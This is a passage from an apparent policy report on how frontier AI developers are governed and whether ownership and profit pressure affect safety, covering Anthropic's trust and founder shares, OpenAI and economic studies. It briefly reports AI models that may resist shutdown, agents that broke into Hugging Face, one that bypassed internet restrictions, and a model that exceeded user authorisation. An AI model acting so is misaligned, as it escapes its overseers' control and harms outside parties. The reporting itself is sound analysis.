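Musk sued, arguing that the tens of millions of dollars he had given OpenAI created a *charitable trust*, which required the recipients to keep using the money for the charitable purpose he gave it for. He said Altman and others broke that trust by turning a charity into a business. Former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them. On 18 May 2026, a federal jury ruled against Musk because he had filed the case too late.

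The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust. Unless an appeals court revives the claim, the case won't settle how far a nonprofit that takes donations for safe AI may go in becoming a company. Musk owns a competitor and had obvious reasons to want OpenAI restricted, but his motives don't affect the legal question, which donors to other AI nonprofits could still raise. So far, the attorneys general are the only outsiders who have made OpenAI accept conditions because of its charitable origins, and they did it by negotiation.

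### Anthropic's trust

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME. Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, but they chose a different governance structure for their own company.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) and was never a charity. Its stated purpose as a PBC is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its second safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single Class T share. This share earns no money and has no vote on most matters, but it lets the trust elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, reportedly four out of seven.

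Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* justifies the arrangement on the grounds that AI has large externalities, and that the more harm a company might do to outsiders, the less one should rely on ordinary shareholder control. Anthropic expected the trust to deal with extreme cases, not day-to-day business. For instance, the trust would make sure the company's leaders have reason to check a model for catastrophic risks rather than rush it to market.

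The trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five, who serve one-year terms, and the trustees elect their own successors. Morley and colleagues explain that in 2023 the trust could fill only one of the board's five seats, and that its share was to grow with time and fundraising. Only in April 2026 did Anthropic announce that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. In a forum discussion of whether the trust really elects a majority, as promised, the business ethics professor Kingston answered, "Kinda." The AI blogger thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest. The trust has four of the seven seats, so losing one would end its majority.

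The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the trustees decided that Dario Amodei was taking reckless risks, they would first have to persuade the directors they had elected to remove him. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with others who agreed, and the new majority could vote to remove him. Some board decisions need more than a bare majority, according to Gioino, which makes the trust's four votes less useful. Many of the staff might also leave with Amodei, a problem OpenAI has faced before.

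When Anthropic set up the trust, it called the design an experiment and included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust became more powerful. A forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. It also noted that the people entitled to enforce the trust agreement were the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can go to court if the trustees neglect them, but Anthropic's trust exists for a purpose and serves humanity as a whole, so it has no named beneficiaries who could sue.

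Fried worries mainly about guardians who harm investors, so he considers the failsafe the best part of the design. He expects that trustees who know investors can remove them will push, but only so far. Someone who worries mainly about unsafe AI should draw the opposite conclusion, because the trustees would have to back down when safety costs investors the most.

That exchange took place before Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters, and the number of these votes each employee has depends almost entirely on how much ordinary stock they have pledged to charity. Anthropic's staff can help defeat the trust by voting, without threatening to leave as OpenAI's staff did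 to defeat their board in 2023. People who have pledged their stock to charity may well be more committed to the mission than an average investor, but they also work for the executives the trust is supposed to check.

### The founders' share

*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, August 2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes to protect them from outside shareholders. The prospectus confirmed this. A company called Founder LLC holds one Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each and together carry the other 49.9%. Google and Amazon, which are suppliers as well as investors, hold Class N shares and have no ordinary vote.

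The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct its use, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't a member.

The founders' share of the vote is much larger than their share of the equity. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that after the listing each of the seven founders owned about 3.2% of the Class A shares, or a little over 22% between them. Those shares gave each founder 1.6% of the total vote. Together with the 50.1% from their Class F shares, the founders have about 61% of the vote.

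The arrangement lasts until about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that an outsider couldn't replace everyone at once. By that time the trust will have lost its most powerful rival for control, and thezvi expects the trust to run the company. He doubts this would do much for safety, because he sees the trust as a good governance body rather than one that specialises in AI safety.

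Anthropic is also a *controlled company* under Nasdaq rules, meaning that one holder or group has most of the power to elect its directors, which lets it skip some of the exchange's usual requirements. Anthropic has used this to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, which would otherwise have only independent members. Its audit and pay committees are still fully independent, according to another Financial Express account of the prospectus. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

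Founder control removes one source of pressure for a hasty release, since investors who dislike a delay can't replace the board. It also makes it easier for a PBC to use its freedom to refuse a takeover. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Gadinis says Twitter's directors couldn't have refused Musk's very high offer merely because they thought him the wrong owner, whereas a PBC's directors could have weighed that. At Anthropic, a buyer would probably have to persuade the founders as well.

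But this arrangement doesn't help if the founders themselves become careless. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says one of the murkier questions is what would happen if the trustees decided the founders were no longer devoted to safety and tried to use their board majority. Outsiders can't predict with much confidence who would win.

### What Anthropic told its investors

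Anthropic devoted 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that AI models might resist shutdown, that criminals might use them to build weapons, and that new models might improve faster than the company could test and safeguard them. It also wrote about its mission, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose."

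Anthropic has warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This warning bears on what directors owe shareholders. Directors of an ordinary corporation can defend almost any sacrifice by predicting that it will pay off in the long term, but Anthropic has said that some of its sacrifices may never pay off and that it may delay or abandon opportunities anyway. An investor who bought shares after reading this would find it hard to claim later that they were misled.

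Companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings should not be read as promises. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an IPO expert, who notes that long lists are common. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic has wide leeway to decide what counts as benefiting humanity, which is much harder to measure than profit.

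Readers disagreed about how frank Anthropic's IPO filing was. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* treats it as one of the wildest prospectuses of the decade. The blogger thezvi thought it downplayed both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The newspaper was probably comparing it with other companies' prospectuses, and thezvi with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. He also found that the core of the business plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of improving AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. The company therefore told investors both that its models may improve too quickly to check and that it has to speed up their improvement.

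Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. The founders' pledge weakens their personal motive to put money before safety, but much of that motive remains. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* gives an offer price of $83, at which each founder's stake was worth nearly $20 billion. Each would keep about $4 billion of that after giving away 80%. Founders may also want to make more money so that they can give more to good causes.

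Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, may influence it more than any of this. The *Los Angeles Times* puts the total at roughly $500 billion, "depending on how one counts". A *Wall Street Journal* report on an earlier draft of the prospectus counted about $450 billion of cloud agreements, and thezvi arrives at roughly $800 billion. The largest items are the same in every count: at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036, more than $110 billion to Google, and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI business, which competes with Anthropic and now rents it chips.

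The payments to SpaceX alone should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter of the year was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, so one supplier's bill comes to more than half of that. Anthropic must pay much of what it owes whether or not it uses the computers. If it stopped training for safety reasons, it would save very little on computing and might lose customers to a rival's newer model. (It could go on selling the models it already had.)

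Anthropic could still clearly afford a short pause. In June 2026 it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. If it had to pay $500 billion evenly over ten years, that would cover more than two and a half years of payments with no revenue. If the total were $800 billion, thezvi's figure, it would cover about a year and eight months. Real payments won't be even, and staff cost money too, but the founders could hold back a model for a few months without ruining the company, though stopping for several years might ruin it.

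### xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. In August 2025 CNBC reported that it had dropped that status by May 2024, at a time when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose. Dropping it seems to have taken no outside consent, in contrast to the year OpenAI spent with the attorneys general, because xAI had never been a charity. It is now part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation that Musk controls. At Anthropic four founders have to agree before they can use their controlling vote, whereas Musk only has to agree with himself.

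Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no shareholders of its own. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in 2014, and later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, ultimately control Alphabet because they hold most of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Google included its motto, "Don't be evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto wasn't legally binding.

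Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is an ordinary corporation whose founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds about 60% of the votes. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. The Straits Times reports that activist shareholders had tried for years to raise the issue at annual meetings, and that Meta had pushed back. Founder control protected Meta from shareholders who wanted more safety, while people hope that at Anthropic it will protect against shareholders who want less.

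| | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who can enforce the mission | Listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation, by replacing directors; the attorneys general of Delaware and California; holders of 2% of the shares | No; plans to list in the first half of 2027 |
| Anthropic | PBC | The trust elects a majority; the founders' votes decide the rest | The trust, by replacing its directors; holders of 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less | Yes, since November 2026 |
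| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | Musk | Nobody; it has no public benefit duty | Yes, through SpaceX, since June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Page and Brin | Nobody; it has no public benefit duty | Yes, through Alphabet |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Zuckerberg | Nobody; it has no public benefit duty | Yes |

Four of the five companies are controlled by founders whom other shareholders can't outvote. The exception is OpenAI, where Altman has no such block of votes but still prevailed over the board, which had the legal power to dismiss him.

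### Pauses and dropped promises

In 2026 several developers held back work or products for safety reasons. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had incidents of its own, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

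OpenAI paused again in September, more broadly, after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. The company stopped other training of its most capable models, along with tests and internal use in which they could operate tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). A few days later Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised it to do.

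OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best available example of a frontier developer giving up revenue because of a safety test. OpenAI was spending far more than it earned and trying to raise money, and Anthropic had released a strong new model that same month. Nobody has published an estimate of what the decision cost, but it can't have been trivial.

It is much less clear that OpenAI's structure produced the decision. A model that exceeds its instructions is dangerous, but it is also a poor product that business customers wouldn't want. The company was also under investigation over the Hugging Face breach, so another accident could have brought lawsuits or new laws. The board of any ordinary corporation could have shelved the model for those reasons. Zuckerberg said that Meta, which has no foundation or trust to make it do so, had also delayed one of its Muse models over safety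 and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). There would be much stronger evidence that OpenAI's structure made a difference if the Foundation's safety committee had blocked a launch that Altman wanted and he had accepted it.

The retreats are just as hard to attribute to structure. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main voluntary commitment on safety, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the models it was building. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The company with the most elaborate structure for resisting commercial pressure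 weakened its best-known promise because of competition. This is weaker evidence about the trust than it might seem, because the directors the trust had appointed didn't become a majority of the board until seven weeks later.

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, also has an escape clause. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. According to thezvi, Anthropic similarly told investors that it won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does, though it will admit outside evaluators without waiting for others.

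There is a serious case for such clauses. If a careful developer stops while a careless one carries on, the world gets the dangerous model anyway, and the careful developer loses money and influence it might have used to make things safer. But suppose three developers each promise to hold back a dangerous model unless a rival releases a similar one. A single release then frees the other two to follow without breaking their promises. Better directors wouldn't solve this, since even a board that cared only about humanity might decide that stopping alone was pointless.

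These cases don't show whether a trust or a foundation makes a developer safer. There are only five companies, they differ in their founders, finances and products as much as in their legal form, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have acted in 2026 as an ordinary corporation. A legal structure can decide who has the final say when executives disagree with the board or trustees overseeing them. Such a disagreement has become public only once at a frontier developer, at OpenAI in November 2023, and the executives won. Anthropic's trustees have not yet fought publicly with its founders, perhaps because they agree, because the trustees have influenced the founders privately, or because the trustees don't expect to win.

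## Whether profit pressure and ownership change safety

Five frontier developers are too few to show whether ownership affects safety, but economists have studied the question in industries with hundreds of firms and decades of accident records. Their results don't support a simple rule that profit-seeking firms are dangerous. There is better evidence that firms neglect safety when they are short of money or close to meeting a financial target, especially when the harm costs them little.

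### Thin profits and near targets

Airlines are a good test of whether profit affects safety because crashes are hard to hide. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compared the number of accidents each airline had in a year with its *operating margin* the year before, which is roughly the share of revenue left after operating costs. An accident was an event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft. Because the margin came from the previous year, the cost of those accidents couldn't have lowered it.

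Her model was:

expected accidents = departures × exp(*b* × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors included the average length of flights, the airline's experience, and the calendar year, since flying became much safer over the period. She estimated *b* at about −0.97, which implies about 7.4% fewer accidents for an airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation in her data). At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

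Taken by itself, this estimate could be due to chance by the usual statistical standard. The link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline's good years with its own bad ones. Lasting differences in management could explain why some airlines both make more money and have fewer crashes than others, but not why the same airline had more accidents after a poor year.

The link was strongest at the smaller airlines in her sample, and she found no clear effect at the largest ones. Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety, may leave them less freedom to cut back. Her main difficulty was that accidents are rare. The average airline had 1.35 a year, and a fatal one about every six years, so dividing the airlines into smaller groups left few accidents to compare. She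 also looked at less serious incidents, which are far more common, but airlines have some discretion over reporting them.

In Rose's study, more profitable airlines were safer. If the same holds for AI, a developer that is short of cash is more worrying than one with large profits, and OpenAI, which has a large cash shortfall, would be among the most worrying. But the comparison is only a rough guide, because passengers can avoid an airline that crashes, while much of the harm from AI may fall on people who are not the developer's customers.

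Profitable companies can be under pressure too. Stock market analysts forecast what a listed company will earn, and investors may punish a company that falls even slightly short. eBay's share price dropped 22% after the company missed the forecast for one quarter of 2004 by one cent. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) asked whether workers get hurt when managers are trying to avoid such a miss. They combined companies' financial data with injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. The sample had 35,350 yearly records from the workplaces of 868 firms, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), a repost of the professors' summary.

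*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reported that injury rates were about 12% higher at firms that met or just beat earnings forecasts than at other firms. The repost gives a range of 5% to 15%. At the firms that met or just beat forecasts, injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with cuts in spending that managers can easily postpone, which probably included training and supervision.

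The study's main weakness is that firms don't land just above a forecast at random. A rush of orders might raise both earnings and injuries without anyone neglecting safety. But it should also produce many injuries at firms that beat their forecasts comfortably, and those firms had lower injury rates. Pressure to reach the target explains this pattern better than strong demand does.

Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, publicised by Brigham Young University, had a similar result. The airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline's results deviated from its profit goal. Madsen doubted that anyone consciously decides to cut safety spending to hit a target.

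Madsen's finding seems to conflict with Rose's, since a terrible year would be a warning sign for safety in her data but fairly safe in his. Both could be true, because Rose used the level of profit and Madsen used its distance from the airline's target. An airline that has already missed its target by a wide margin gains little by rushing a repair this month, while one that has had low profits for years may be unable to replace its old aircraft.

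Caskey and Ozel's work suggests that the risky time for a frontier developer is shortly before a target it could reach by releasing early. Anthropic now faces quarterly forecasts as a listed company. OpenAI doesn't yet, but Brockman's memo about revenue could create much the same pressure.

Analysts may also improve safety. According to *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, firms with more analyst coverage have lower injury rates, especially where internal governance is weak or few workers belong to unions. Managers are also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts are present. Analysts' forecasts create pressure, but analysts also watch how managers respond to it, so being listed could improve or worsen safety overall.

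### Listed companies, private companies and private equity

Studies that compare listed and private companies are also divided. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) found fewer workplace injuries at listed firms than at comparable private ones. It attributes the difference to attention from newspapers, which write more about safety problems at listed firms, and from regulators, which make more unscheduled inspections there and impose larger penalties for what they find. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed firms than at private ones, as one would expect if press coverage had been keeping listed firms careful. However, companies choose whether to list, and those that do may already have been better run or better funded.

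In coal mining, by contrast, Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, used records of individual American mines and found that safety deteriorated under listed ownership. In their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they noted that listing could also have improved safety in theory, since a listed company has to disclose more about an accident and has more reputation to lose. Their evidence comes from a single industry, where managers can often produce more coal by putting miners at greater risk.

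Pollution is closer than workplace injuries to the main worry about AI because it harms outsiders, whereas workers know that their job is dangerous and can ask for higher pay or leave. *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Shive and Forster, 2020) compared American companies' greenhouse gas emissions and Environmental Protection Agency penalties. Independent private firms polluted less and incurred fewer penalties than listed firms, but private firms with financial backers such as private equity funds did about as badly as listed firms. Among listed firms, those with larger boards and more shares held by mutual funds emitted less. The study is observational, so independent private firms may have done better because founders who keep a company private care more about the neighbours. Greenhouse gases are also a steady and mostly lawful by-product, unlike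 a sudden accident.

*Private equity* funds buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit after a few years. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* describes a decline in injuries after such buyouts, even though one might expect these owners to be the most likely to cut corners. OSHA inspectors were also less likely to find violations after a buyout, which makes it less likely that the new owners were merely hiding injuries. Companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market through an IPO, typically the most profitable way for a fund to sell. The buyers may therefore have improved safety because doing so was profitable, or safety may have improved as part of better management generally.

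Private equity had a much worse effect on nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and colleagues, 2024) used the records of patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, and estimated that private equity ownership raised patients' mortality by about 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell. Homes that private equity funds had bought took in healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have made those homes look safer than they were. To correct for this, the study used how far patients lived from each nursing home, because people tend to choose one nearby for reasons unrelated to how ill they are. The estimate depends on distance having no other connection with patients' survival, which is plausible but which nobody can fully verify.

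Even this compares private equity with a mixture of other owners, many of whom also want a profit. *Comparison of Mortality Between Private For-Profit and Private Not-For-Profit Hemodialysis Centers* (Devereaux and colleagues, 2002) came closer to testing the effect of having shareholders. Dialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. The paper pooled eight studies of American dialysis centres (a *meta-analysis*) and found that patients at for-profit centres had an 8% higher risk of death. The plausible range was 4% to 13%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But patients were not assigned to centres at random. The studies adjusted for differences such as age and other illnesses, but part of the 8% may reflect differences between patients that the studies missed.

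### Nuclear reactors under competition

From the late 1990s, many American states opened electricity generation to competition, and about half of the country's nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power at market prices. State regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs plus a fair return, so customers might end up paying for a breakdown. The new owners had to pay for breakdowns themselves but could keep whatever they saved, and some policymakers feared that they would cut spending on safety.

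Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found no sign of this. She used a *difference-in-differences* method, comparing the change in safety at the transferred reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that stayed with regulated utilities. This comparison cancels out improvements that happened everywhere, such as better equipment. The two groups had similar safety records before the first transfers.

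An earlier version of the article, part of her dissertation, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), gives detailed figures for 103 reactors. After a transfer, unplanned power changes (mostly emergency shutdowns) fell by 17%, fires by 46% and serious enforcement actions by 35%, relative to the other reactors. These estimates are imprecise, and each is compatible with no change, but they make a large deterioration unlikely. For unplanned power changes and enforcement actions, the data rule out an increase of more than about 6% at the usual level of confidence. The transferred reactors also ran for more of the year, which gave them more time in which something could go wrong. For a given amount of running, unplanned power changes fell by 28%, a statistically strong result.

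This is mostly because an idle reactor loses its owner a lot of money. Hausman cites running costs of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and 4.05 cents for plants that burn fossil fuel to make steam. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24 million kilowatt-hours a day. If the market price equals the fossil plants' running cost, a day's shutdown loses the owner about $450,000 in profit, before any repairs. A utility with regulated prices might have passed much of that on to its customers.

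Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, checked the finding on unplanned shutdowns. After they corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods, the improvement was much smaller. It was not statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The dispute is about whether safety improved. A finding of no clear improvement does not support the fear that competition made the reactors more dangerous.

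Hausman (2014) pointed out more important limits herself in an article for a London School of Economics blog. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, the main reason people worry about nuclear power. The law also limits what a plant's owner has to pay after a catastrophe, so the owner's private incentives to be careful aren't enough. Her explanation relies on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, since closure is how poor safety reduces profit. An owner who expects to shut a plant soon has less to lose by skipping repairs.

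The reactor study is also weaker evidence about shareholders than it first seems, because the utilities that gave up their reactors were mostly investor-owned too. The change was in whether the owner kept the gains and paid for the failures.

### Why the results differ

The results make more sense when one asks who suffers from poor safety and how much of the cost comes back to the owner.

| Setting | Who is harmed | What the harm costs the owner | What researchers found |
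|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Passengers and crew | Aircraft, customers, higher insurance premiums | More accidents after years of low profit, mainly at smaller airlines |
| Nuclear reactors | Workers and, in a disaster, the public | Heavy losses during a shutdown, but limited liability for a disaster | No deterioration under competitive owners |
| Factories and other workplaces | Workers | Compensation, fines, lost contracts | Fewer injuries at listed firms and after buyouts, more at firms just meeting forecasts |
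| Coal mines | Miners | Compensation and fines, against gains in output | Worse safety under listed owners |
| Dialysis centres and nursing homes | Frail patients | Often little, because families can't easily judge the care | More deaths under for-profit or private equity ownership |
| Pollution | Outsiders | Penalties, when regulators impose them | More pollution from listed firms than from independent private ones |

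How visible a failure is matters a great deal. Everyone notices a plane crash, and a reactor shutdown shows up immediately on the power grid. A nursing home with too few nurses may have a few more deaths each year among people who were already ill, and no family can tell whether the shortage caused its relative's death. Researchers need the records of a great many patients to detect the increase.

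Making safety problems visible doesn't help much if the owner loses nothing from them. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between earnings pressure and injuries where injuries were harder for managers to ignore: in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and in firms with many government contracts, which they could lose over a bad safety record.

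Thin margins make safety worse, as Rose found, because a company that can't borrow may postpone maintenance it knows it needs. A regulator can make hidden problems visible, impose costs that the market doesn't, and stop a struggling company from cutting the spending that matters most for safety. Every industry in the table has a regulator, so these studies measure the difference owners make when their choices are already limited.

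Frontier developers compare badly on most of these points. An attack on another company's computers may be discovered quickly, as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was, but a model's help with a fraud or a weapon may leave no trace. Outsiders bear much of the harm. Margins are often negative, and a delay can be expensive. American developers also have no regulator like the nuclear industry's, which stations inspectors permanently at plants and can order a reactor to close. Developers lose business when customers notice that a model is unreliable, but this gives them little reason to worry about risks customers never see.

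### Scorecards for AI developers

There are no accident statistics for AI developers comparable to those for airlines. The closest substitutes are scorecards, which mostly grade what companies do and disclose about safety rather than how much harm they cause.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on safety. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on eight companies under 35 headings in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. A panel of outside experts then graded the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of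 AI much more capable than today's.

The grades look at first like evidence that corporate form matters, because the two companies with a public benefit duty and a separate body to protect their mission took the top two places among eight. If grades were unrelated to form, the chance of that would be 1 in 28, or about 4%.

That calculation overstates the evidence. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the two companies are hardly independent cases. People who worry about AI are more likely both to choose an unusual company structure and to write long safety policies, and they might have written the same policies under an ordinary structure. The panel also grades company structure, so a small part of the match is automatic. DeepMind, a division of an ordinary listed corporation, came close behind. A 1 in 28 result is also less impressive when someone calculates the odds after noticing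 the pattern.

A second scorecard covers the voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing their models and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed marking scheme for the eight commitments to score each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average was a little over half. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.

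A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might have good security and sensible reasons not to describe it, so the scores measure openness at least as much as conduct. Openness is useful to a regulator, but it isn't the same as safety. Corporate form doesn't explain much here either. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled, ranked first, but it is only one company. Ten of the sixteen companies were publicly listed and the other six had private investors, so the group included no developer without investors for comparison.

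Neither scorecard has been shown to predict accidents. OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments, but in July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't prove the scores worthless, because OpenAI also had some of the most capable agents, and a company with weaker agents could have been more careless without causing one. Separating the effects of carelessness and capability would require comparing companies with similar models but different owners, and there are very few of those.

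Better scoring can't fix the problem of having so few developers to compare. Suppose there are ten, five of each legal form, and the yearly chance of a serious accident is 20% for each developer of one form and 10% for each developer of the other. The first form is twice as dangerous, a far larger difference than any in the studies of dialysis or nursing homes. Yet in slightly more than half of all years, the more dangerous group would have no more companies with accidents than the safer group. Rose's main analysis by airline size used 726 yearly observations, and collecting as many from ten developers would take more than seventy years. By then the companies, and probably the technology, would have little in common with today's.

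In a case study, an investigator can find out who wanted to delay a release, who overruled them, and what reasons they gave. This could show that a board or a trust changed a particular decision, but not how often boards and trusts do this.

### Shareholders as a legal test

The evidence doesn't support a law that imposes special safety duties on frontier developers with shareholders and exempts the rest. Where researchers found that ownership or financial pressure worsened outcomes, the differences were often around a tenth: 8% for deaths in dialysis, 11% for deaths in nursing homes, and about 12% for injuries at firms that just met their forecasts. A tenth more deaths is a serious matter for a health regulator, but a difference of that size is a poor basis for deciding whom a safety law should cover.

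Suppose two equally large groups of firms do the same hazardous work, and the group with shareholders has 110 accidents while the group without has 100. A law that covered only the first group would miss nearly half the accidents. It would also exempt almost no frontier developers, since even OpenAI and Anthropic have shareholders. A stock market listing is no better a test, because researchers disagree about whether it makes workplaces safer.

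Ownership may well matter much more in AI than in these industries. Regulators set a minimum standard for dialysis centres, reactors and airlines, and without one, owners who wanted to cut costs could have cut much further. But a nonprofit developer without a regulator would face much of the same pressure, so that possibility supports a minimum standard for every developer at least as strongly as it supports a special one for developers with shareholders.

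A company's finances are more useful as a warning sign than as a test of whether the law covers it. Rose thought her results could help the FAA decide where to focus extra inspections, since a struggling small airline deserved more attention than its size alone would suggest. An AI regulator could likewise look more closely at a developer that was running out of cash or had promised investors a new model by the end of the quarter, whatever its legal form.

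## Whether the rules for ordinary firms are enough

If having shareholders doesn't justify special duties for frontier developers, perhaps they need none, as supporters of equal rules believe. These developers sell products for profit, as sawyer insisted when objecting to the word "lab", and companies that do that already answer to a large body of law. In an online comment about AI regulation, Heather Alexander pointed out that American AI companies must follow every rule that applies to corporations, and that anyone they harm can sue them, just as with companies that mine minerals or make chocolate bars. She left open whether AI companies also need rules of their own.

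### The case for equal rules

Much existing law applies to AI unchanged. *Negligence* law makes a company pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. *Product liability* law makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, in some cases even if the manufacturer was careful. Consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive customers, securities law forbids them to deceive investors, and criminal law covers fraud and breaking into computers.

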